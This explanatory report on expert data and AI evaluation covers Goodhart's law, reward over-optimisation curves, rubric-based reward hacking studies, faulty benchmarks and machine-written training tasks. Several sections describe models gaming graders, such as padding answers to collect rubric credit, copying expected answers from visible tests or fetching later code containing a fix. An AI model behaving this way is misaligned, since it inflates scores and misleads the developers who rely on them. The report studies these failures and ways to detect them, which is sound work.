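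Surge also used only one training set size in each experiment. To find out whether expert data is a bottleneck, a laboratory would need to measure how much another thousand tasks improve a model already trained on a hundred thousand, and compare that with the improvement from spending the same money on more attempts at the existing tasks. It can't infer this from the gain from the first thousand tasks, because the easiest improvements may come first. Neither model came close to mastering what it was trained on. After training, GLM 4.6 still failed 63% of the new CoreCraft tasks, and no one has tested whether more tasks, more training or a better starting model would have eliminated most of those failures.

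## What goes wrong when the test becomes the target

The gains in Surge's experiments are good news only if a higher score still means better work, and this becomes less certain the harder a laboratory trains on the score. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People apply the term to at least four different failures, and a check that finds one can miss the others.

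### Four failures with one name

Suppose a model's average score on liability memos like the lawyer's rises from 50% to 80%, yet the lawyers who use it notice no improvement. Any of these could be the reason:

| Failure | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model lists several possible caps, including $3.0 million, and the grader gives credit for the right one | Have a lawyer or a stricter grader regrade the same memos |
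| Overfitting | Every training contract set the cap as a multiple of fees, and the model applies that rule to contracts with a fixed cap | Test the model on new contracts |
| Contamination | The test memo was in the training data, and the model repeats its figures | Change the figures in the ledger and see whether the answer changes |
| Training to the test | Researchers saw that a benchmark was full of liability caps and bought thousands of similar tasks | Test the model on contract work that somebody else chose |

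Reward hacking depends on a grader that gives credit it shouldn't. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model can "fix" a bug by looking up a later version of the project's code, which already contains the fix. Hidden tests expose some cheating, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that honest code can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, because the visible tests leave out some cases. The paper's monitor therefore looks for code that copies expected answers from the visible tests. The size of the gap between visible and hidden results is still some evidence of cheating. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, most runs did slightly worse on held-out data, but the gap was much larger in runs that a judge had labelled as hacking. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so this is only weak confirmation.

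A model overfits, without cheating, when it learns something that works on the training tasks but fails elsewhere. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak coding models all came close to full marks on the tests they could see. Even the best did worse on hidden tests of the same software, and the weaker ones did much worse. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, but by the stricter definition in *Countdown-Code*, some of it is probably overfitting.

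In February 2026, OpenAI gave contamination as one reason for no longer relying on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination is sometimes deliberate. According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the hidden side of China's data industry, some data companies help AI developers raise their scores by rewording test questions. A simple search for copied text would miss the reworded questions.

Developers can train a model to a test without putting any of the test's questions in the training data. Huxiu describes data companies that publish a benchmark most models fail, then sell training tasks from the same source. Some of these benchmarks are hard only because the grader rejects valid answers or the instructions are ambiguous. Huxiu's report relies heavily on unnamed insiders and a researcher's blog, so it can't show how common this is. Keeping half of the benchmark private would not reveal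 the problem, since the purchased tasks resemble the public and private questions equally closely. Detecting it requires a separate test of the same work.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation when models still learned mainly from people's choices between answers. Collecting enough human choices would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained other, mostly much smaller reward models as proxies to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to score well on one of these proxy models and tracked its score from the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

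For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the trained model's distance from the starting model. To be exact, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models assign probabilities to answers. The constant α sets how much moving away from the starting model helps, and β sets how quickly the benefit fades. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

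| Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (the peak) | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | about 0 |

Training that continues to a distance of 7.4 therefore loses all its gains. The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With this method, the gold score followed d(α − βd), a formula they chose from results with up to 1,000 answers and then checked with up to 60,000. More labelled pairs raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs learned almost nothing.

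These were GPT-3-era models, and the three researchers warned that the formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a grader. The general shape of the formulas has held up so far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

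Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how much data safe optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the divergence, or d². Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing, and only more comparisons help. They help very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises √ln M by just 40%, and a developer who wants to double K safely has to square M. The formula fitted the experiments well, though for the smallest reward models ln M without the square root did about equally well. A large model supplied all the labels, and the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, so targeted questions to human experts might teach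 a reward model more per answer.

### Rubric scores against independent judgment

Rubrics seem harder to exploit than a reward model because they list what a good answer contains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how easily models can exploit rubrics. All the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells expert data and benefits if developers conclude they need better rubrics.

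The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics, so the experiment did not test expert-written ones. In separate runs, they used a weak, cheap grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded answers to test questions but did not affect the training.

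Every 25 training steps, they picked out the criteria that the training grader had newly begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the model gained credit for criteria worth 40 points, and all three panel members rejected 26 of those points, the rate would be 65%. The measure probably understates the hacking, because it doesn't count credit that even one panel member accepts.

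| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% (medicine), 76% (science) | 92% in both |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training (21.4% before) | peaked at 29.3%, ended at 27.7% | peaked at 31.9%, ended at 31.6% |

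With the weak grader, then, the model was by the end mostly learning to get undeserved credit. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did much the same in medicine. The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often: they gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but not specific enough. In the lawyer's case, a lenient grader might give a memo credit for the notice date when the memo says only to check the deadline. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

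A better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness had fallen from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

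Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors and other faults. A model can meet more of the inclusion criteria by adding material, but each added claim may be false. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. On its questions, judges with and without the rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the study's own questions. That fits the explanation, but the questions also differ, and nobody retrained the model with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the padding went away. The lawyer's rubric gives 11 of its 48 points (23%) to criteria such as a page limit and a penalty for bad advice.

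The stronger grader roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and cut it by four-fifths in science. Even in the science run, the best of the four, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time. Stopping earlier would also have helped with the weak grader, and the study describes a way to tell when to stop. The model writes answers given the rubric, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is still learning what the rubric requires. Under the weak grader, it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training score was still climbing.

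All the final judges were models. They agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that was measured on other answers, and no expert read the trained model's answers. The study also had only one training run per setting, on models far weaker than the frontier. It is good evidence that a rubric score can rise while quality falls, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens at leading laboratories. Barber and Denain's interviewees still ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

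### Sutskever's criticism

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever suggested that researchers often train to the test without meaning to. He said he found it hard to explain why models do so well on difficult evaluations while their economic impact lags so far behind. For example, a user may ask a model to fix a bug and get a second bug, then complain about the second and get the first one back.

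Part of his explanation is that developers pretrain on all the text they can get but have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and researchers who want good scores on release day take ideas from the evaluations. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on tests and disappoint in use. He compares such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100. Patel remarked that, on this view, the researchers are the real reward hackers.

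Sutskever called this a possible explanation and gave no measurements. He has a stake in it, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on new research rather than on scaling up current methods. The company had raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Meanwhile, models have improved at real work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has nearly quadrupled since February 2026. This weakens the criticism a little, though developers can also target a published index of freelance work.

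Patel himself raised the reply that if programming contests don't teach a model good judgment about a codebase, developers can add environments that do. Foody told Sequoia Capital that labs need to cover all the workplaces, applications and tasks in the economy. Once the tests include everything people want done, researchers who aim at the tests are also aiming at useful work.

For this to work, the tests have to cover actual use, including rare cases. Mechanize's GBA Eval gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that runs Game Boy Advance games. The model can compare its work with a perfect emulator at any time. Most models checked only that the games started, and none played them, so their emulators booted well but broke down during play. Erdil adds that once developers have fixed the obvious bugs in complicated software, they depend on users to report the rare ones.

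Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a set of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. A developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In a service with a million uses a day, the same failure would occur about 100 times a day.

Coverage may not need to be so thorough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Patel in *Ryan Greenblatt* that the training environments of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos probably look very different from its real use. He thinks that transfer, plus a small amount of data close to real use, makes up for much of the difference. This is an outsider's impression. If he is right, developers can address Sutskever's concern with far fewer tasks than Foody wants, though they would need nearly all of those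 tasks if models generalise as badly as Sutskever thinks.

The tests also have to get harder as models improve. CoreCraft's tasks lost much of their difficulty within a year, and people tend to give a better model harder work, so a set that covers this year's use will miss part of next year's. Covering more jobs doesn't fix bad graders either. If a laboratory had a task for every job in the economy, but every task had an exploitable rubric, training on those tasks would teach its model to exploit rubrics in every job.

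### Remedies and the expert work they need

Held-out tasks are the basic protection against overfitting, and experts have to write them even though no model will ever train on them. Their scores become less reliable as a laboratory uses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a laboratory compares 100 equally good versions on a held-out set, and chance moves each score by about 1 point. The top-scoring version will look about 2.5 points better than it is. To measure that version accurately, the laboratory needs another set that nobody has used for choosing between versions.

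Using different graders for training and testing helps detect reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from a different family, and treats a widening gap between the two scores as the warning sign. A grader that is always slightly too generous doesn't affect this check, because it raises all its scores by the same amount. Researchers can also test the detectors by planting known biases in a grader and seeing when a model begins to exploit them, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. But two graders with the same rubric will both reward padding. Researchers also have to check the second grader against human judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field to check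 their panel.

Expert spot checks can find faults that the rubric leaves out. They work best on the highest-scoring answers, because successful hacking produces high scores. If 3% of the memos with perfect scores are unfit to send, a lawyer who reads 100 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes a memo, the reading takes about 33 hours, and the next version of the model may have different faults.

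Periodic renewal means collecting new judgments on what the current model produces. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the training into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each would raise the true reward by about β × d × ln k. At the peak of the invented curve above, four rounds would add 1.9 to a reward of 1.36. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Every doubling of k adds the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many extra rounds as the one before. Environment builders do something similar by hand. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

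Some remedies use compute in place of experts. A developer can pay for a stronger grader or stop training earlier. *Rubric Dropout* also leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in model-written rubrics before training starts. These methods should reduce the expert hours that a given amount of training needs, but for now only somebody who knows the work can establish that a client would accept the result.

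Heavier optimisation therefore creates some demand for experts, mostly for testing and checking. This demand may be modest, since a few thousand verdicts are few compared with the tasks in a large training run. But the work has to be repeated for each new model, which complicates Foody's argument that a company pays only once for an environment that teaches a model to do a job. The company may pay once for the first version of the environment, then keep paying experts to check whether the score still measures how well a model does the job.

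## Why good expert data is hard to produce

Companies that build training tasks find it easier to recruit experts than to get usable tasks from them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories said that people who can oversee the work are also hard to find. Experts' time doesn't look especially scarce. Foody reported that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, which would be enough for 250,000 task drafts at ten hours each. Buyers are short of checked tasks that a model can learn from.

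Barber and Denain's interviewees also wanted such tasks written by people who know their field and have spent a lot of time with the strongest models, because those people can tell what the models still get wrong. The lawyer who wrote the liability memo needed to know contract law, but she also needed to judge whether an amendment in a separate file would lead a model to the wrong answer.

### From a draft to a usable task

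The lawyer's first draft consists of the instruction, the files, the reference answer and the rubric. Most faults arise at this stage. For example, she changed the names and figures of a real dispute, and could easily have left an old figure in an email.

A second lawyer then solves the task with the instruction and the files but not the answer. Suppose he arrives at a cap of $3.6 million instead of $3.0 million. Either he confused the fees invoiced with the fees paid, or the agreement doesn't make clear which counts. The two lawyers have to work out which it was, and if the agreement is unclear, the first lawyer has to rewrite it.

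A blind solution is a strong check if the two lawyers make different mistakes. Suppose each independently gets the answer wrong 10% of the time, and two wrong answers match one time in five. The lawyers would agree on 81.2% of tasks, and only 0.25% of those answers would be wrong. They would have to resolve the other 18.8% together. The check is much weaker if the lawyers share a bad habit, such as one they both learned at the same firm.

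The task then goes through trial runs, in which a model attempts it perhaps 64 times, to see whether the pass rate is in the useful range. This step mostly uses computing power, but somebody also has to read a sample of the attempts. If a bad memo gets a high score, the rubric or the grader is too generous, and if a good memo gets a low score, it is too strict. The lawyer rewrites the faulty criteria and has the old attempts graded again. If she has to change the files or the instruction, the model has to attempt the task again.

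Finally, a reviewer accepts or rejects the task. The table shows how 100 drafts move through these steps, using made-up figures for the hours and rejections.

| Step | Tasks at the start | Hours per task | Total hours | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Blind solution and comparison | 100 | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| Reading the trial runs | 80 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Repairing the grader | 60 | 5 | 300 | 10 |
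| Final review | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0 |

The 50 usable tasks take 1,830 hours, or 36.6 hours each, although drafting one takes only ten hours. Halving the drafting time would reduce the average to 26.6 hours per usable task. Halving the number of tasks dropped at each step would reduce it to 26.2 hours, so better instructions and supervision for the writers can save as much time as doubling their speed.

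A seller can also skip most of these steps, and a buyer may not notice until a model has trained on the result. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that sellers often have an AI write a copy of a website and deliver it full of bugs, leaving the market with many useless environments.

### How many published tasks are faulty

Nobody outside the industry can audit the tasks that AI labs buy, but several groups have audited public benchmarks. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in Python projects. OpenAI made it in 2024 by asking engineers to review 1,699 tasks from an older set, three per task, and keeping 500. Many of those 500 still turned out to be faulty.

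OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests relies on a function called "get_annotation", a name that the instruction never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
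- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the instruction didn't ask for. In one case a programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the instruction describes only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The engineers judged 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%) to be faulty. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model. But if the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room for real improvement.

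OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200, and human engineers counted 249. The best models passed 80.3% of the set, so they must have passed some broken tasks, partly because some tests check too little and accept incomplete work. SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass its tests.

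Both sets reuse bug reports and tests that programmers wrote for each other, and OpenAI blames many of the faults on this. It recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. But physics benchmarks that experts wrote for this purpose also have many faults.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited physicists, most of them at Yale, to audit six evaluation sets. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In an initial run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the 202 questions. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 of these cases, the grader in 4, and the model in 8. At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore faulty or had faulty reference answers.

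CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, gives a better estimate of the overall error rate because the auditors looked at every problem. They found faults in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped the other, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

A problem can be faulty even if its physics is correct. In another of the six sets, one problem was to find the energy of a magnetic system, but the wording didn't specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. An author who has always used one of them may not realise that the question is ambiguous.

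The auditors could see the models' answers, and some may have wrongly judged a sound question faulty because a model's answer was persuasive. Deciding the intended meaning of an ambiguous question also takes judgment. But even if a third of their verdicts on CMT-Benchmark were wrong, 40% of the problems would still be faulty.

Training on faulty tasks can also teach a model the wrong thing. If the tests require a name that the instruction never mentions, the algorithm rewards the attempts that happened to guess it. If the reference answer is wrong, the algorithm rewards the attempts that made the same mistake.

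### Why better models make faults matter more

A small share of faulty tasks matters little while models fail most of the sound ones, but it matters a lot once they pass nearly all of them. If 5% of the tasks in a set are faulty and no model can pass them, a model that passes every sound task still scores only 95%.

| Share of sound tasks the model fails | Share of its failures caused by faulty tasks |
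|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 2% | 72% |

The failures of the strongest model in the table mostly reveal mistakes in the test, rather than weaknesses in the model as they do for the weakest one. As models improve, the test's makers therefore have to find more of its mistakes just to keep it as informative as before.

High reliability is especially hard to measure. To find out which tasks a model can do 99% of the time, METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model could score only 98%, so it would seem unable to do tasks of any length with 99% reliability.

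### Mistakes in the experts' answers

Checking also gets harder when a model becomes more accurate than the person who wrote the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers, changing it enough that nobody could look up or guess the answer.

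GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they asked the contributors about these answers, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every case, the model's answer matched the corrected one. The only problem it failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution depends partly on a play on words. None of the other four models solved it either.

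After the final runs, an automated check found two more problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. The researchers accepted answers to these in any convention the models had used.

The contributors were specialists working on problems close to their own papers, so the errors are unlikely to reflect a lack of expertise. Long calculations give even specialists many chances to make a mistake. When a model's answer differed from the reference answer, the model used to be wrong nearly every time, and a grader could mark it wrong without checking further. Now someone has to find out which answer is wrong, and that can mean redoing a day's work.

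Checking only the mismatches also misses any error that the model and the expert share. This matters little in TheoPhysEval, because two solvers would rarely reach the same wrong number by accident. It matters more for a medical or legal rubric, because a misconception common in the profession is probably also common in the model's training text.

Better models also help with checking. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any of them. But the engineers read only the flagged tasks, so the audit didn't measure how many faults the filter missed.

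It is also getting harder to find problems that the best models fail. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of with unpublished, easily verified answers, and Astra still solved nearly all of them. Writers can make problems harder by exploiting a model's particular weaknesses, but such problems may have little to do with normal work. Making tasks longer is a more natural way to increase difficulty.

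### Timing people on long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to check because a person has to do them, as METR has learned from measuring models' time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the models, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.

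METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more than 800 human attempts at tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said these attempts cost more than $150,000, and that the team had made as few tasks as it could because good ones are very expensive to create from scratch.

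If the $150,000 paid for all of those hours, each hour cost about $60. Suppose METR wants to time three successful attempts at a task, and half of all attempts fail but take just as long. It would need six attempts, which would cost $720 for a two-hour task and $14,400 for a forty-hour one. The longer task would probably cost more than that, since more people would fail or give up.

Meanwhile, models have become too capable for the tasks to measure well. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 of the suite's 170 original tasks and revised the definitions or human completion times of 53 others. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported that by April AI could do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In May, METR began to warn that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

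METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but these times are estimates. METR had already used estimates for some tasks where it had no reliable measure of how long people take.

Rough human times are good enough for some purposes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed attempts and for times based on very few people. The time it takes for models' horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other. METR can therefore show fairly well how fast models are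 improving, but not whether a particular model's horizon is two days or four.

The cost of human attempts also affects which tasks get made. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because having few such tasks keeps human baselines cheaper. But much professional work does penalize single mistakes, as when the lawyer's client could lose its claim by sending the notice a day late.

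Training tasks don't require measuring how long a person takes, but a buyer who wants proof that a task is possible still needs someone to complete it. For a week-long task, someone has to spend a week solving it blind, which might cost more than drafting the task.

### Contractors' incentives

Contractors may also fail at a task because their pay gives them little reason to finish it. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR gives little weight to its contractors' success rates because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. When a contractor gives up after 20 hours, METR can't easily tell whether the task was impossible, too hard for that person, or not worth another 20 hours.

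Contractors may also use AI to do work that the buyer is paying a person to do. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a laboratory can make sure that contractors are not "just using LLMs". None of the interviewees gave a figure for how common this is, but contractors paid a fixed amount per task can earn more per hour by letting a model write the draft. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but a contractor can still bill three hours for work that a model did in a minute.

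This undermines the blind solution in particular. If both lawyers ask the same model, and it consistently gives the same wrong answers on 10% of tasks, they will agree on every task and 10% of the agreed answers will be wrong. When the lawyers made independent mistakes at the same rate, 0.25% of the agreed answers were wrong. The buyer would see excellent agreement and have no reason to look further.

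AI help isn't always harmful. Some TheoPhysEval contributors used AI while solving their problems, and a lawyer might sensibly ask a model to check her arithmetic. AI help does harm when the buyer mistakenly believes that two opinions are independent.

A laboratory's needs change as its models improve, and if it cancels a project without notice, the contractors lose their income. Contractors who expect this have little reason to spend unpaid hours learning a complicated grading guide, or to report a fault in a task that the buyer has already accepted. Employing them permanently, as Mechanize's founders expected laboratories to do, would give them more reason to care about the result, but the employer would also have to pay them between projects.

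### Knowledge that experts cannot hand over

Expert knowledge is also hard to put into a task because much of it is tacit, meaning that experts learned it through practice and can't fully explain it. An experienced lawyer may sense that a supplier will settle without being able to say why. METR leaves such knowledge out of its tasks so that they are fair to both people and models. It says its two-hour tasks therefore resemble two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

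Other knowledge is easy to write down but belongs to an employer or a client. The lawyer can invent a retailer and a hosting supplier, but she can't disclose how her firm negotiates or what a real supplier conceded last year. Confidentiality also makes her task harder to check, because the second lawyer can't compare the invented dispute with the real one to see whether she left out something important.

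Experts may also want to keep their best material for themselves. Chandra and colleagues needed problems whose solutions nobody would publish soon, which ruled out much of what the contributors were working on. The contributors instead supplied variations on finished papers and calculations from old notes. Expert data will tend towards what experts and their employers don't mind giving away, unless buyers pay enough to change their minds.

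### The future supply of experts

People become experts partly by doing simpler work for several years. If AI takes over that work, fewer people may eventually be able to write and check difficult tasks.

TheoPhysEval provides some evidence that this could happen. Chandra and colleagues say that some of its problems would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the methods while getting an original result. They no longer consider such problems suitable unless everyone understands that the only purpose is to learn. This is the judgment of experienced physicists about their own field, and they did not measure whether students are learning less or leaving.

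Students can learn from problems that somebody else has already solved, as physics students always have. The risk is probably larger in jobs where employers pay beginners for useful work and the training is a by-product. A law firm that no longer needs juniors to review contracts may not pay them just to practise.

A sharp fall in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose people count as experts from their 10th to their 40th year in a profession, and the number entering it halves in 2027 and stays there. The number of experts would not begin to fall until 2037. By 2047, ten of the thirty annual groups of experts would be half their former size, and the total would be down by 17%. A future shortage of experts can't explain why good tasks are scarce now. By the 2040s, laboratories may also need very different help from people, or no help at all.

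Small specialities could run short of experts sooner than large ones. One TheoPhysEval problem required a deep understanding of holography (an approach to quantum gravity) and familiarity with the right numerical techniques. Chandra and colleagues estimate that only a few experts had both before AI agents arrived. In a field that small, finding a second person to check an answer can become noticeably harder if a few students choose another field.

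## Whether AI can produce the data itself

Good tasks take many expert hours, so a laboratory would like its models to produce them instead. Foody's third premise is that people have to write the missing measures. Making a task like the liability memo involves writing the instruction and the files, solving the problem, and writing the rubric for judging other answers. A model could take over one of these jobs and still be poor at another. Models have already taken over a lot of the work where a program can check whether an answer is right.

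### Solving without human examples

Developers used to show a model human solutions before they started reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. It trained a pretrained model on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions could be checked automatically. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct solutions and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer, and did not use a second model to judge the reasoning.

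During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its attempts also grew longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps, presumably because attempts that did so reached the right answer more often.

People had still written the problems, the answers and the tests, along with the text from which the model first learned mathematics. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because no rule penalised either fault. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that annotators had edited.

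### Tasks that machines write

The simplest way to turn one task into many is to use a template. A program could vary the fees, dates and percentages in the lawyer's task, work out the correct cap and notice date for each version, and produce ten thousand liability disputes overnight. It could also check whether an answer gets the figure and date right and stays within the page limit, which together carry 22 of the 40 positive points in her rubric. It couldn't check the argument about gross negligence, and a model trained on ten thousand versions of one dispute would probably learn that dispute rather than contract law.

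Software offers more variety, because programmers have already written working code and tests for it. A program can add a bug to the code and keep the result as a task if some of the tests then fail. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used 19,000 bug-fixing tasks from a public collection that covers 117 code repositories.

A model can also set tasks for itself. In one system that Li and colleagues review, a model explores a set of tools and writes tasks, each with a grading program, a sample solution and some answers that should fail. The same model then trains on the tasks. This resembles self-play, in which a program such as AlphaGo Zero gets better at Go by playing itself, except that the model writes its own grader, while the winner in Go is determined by fixed rules. The sample solution shows that an answer can pass and the failing answers show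 that the grader rejects something, but neither shows that the grader is right or that the task is worth learning. Other systems give the task-writing model real documents, which keeps its tasks factual, or train it too, so that its tasks change as the solver improves.

Li and colleagues measured how much a reliable check adds to machine-made tasks. They started with programming tasks that already had tests, and had a model turn each one into a conversation in which a simulated user reveals requirements gradually or changes them. The simulated users were based on records of real people working with coding agents. The researchers kept a conversation only if the model they were training scored at most 40% on it and a stronger model scored at least 70%. Training on these conversations raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a model's judgment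 replaced the tests as the check on trial solutions, the average reached only 25.0, 9 points lower. One of the benchmarks consisted of conversations made in much the same way, which probably inflated the gains with either check.

Deciding what to test seems to be harder for models than producing tasks. In another experiment, Li and colleagues asked Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks of AI research skills. Each had ten tasks, and Muse Spark revised it over ten rounds using its own results and those of a weaker model. The difficulty of one benchmark, on whether a scientist's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, depended heavily on how much direction a person had given. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

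| Direction from people | Muse Spark 1.1's score | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model also chose the subject) | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| A detailed specification and a list of sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

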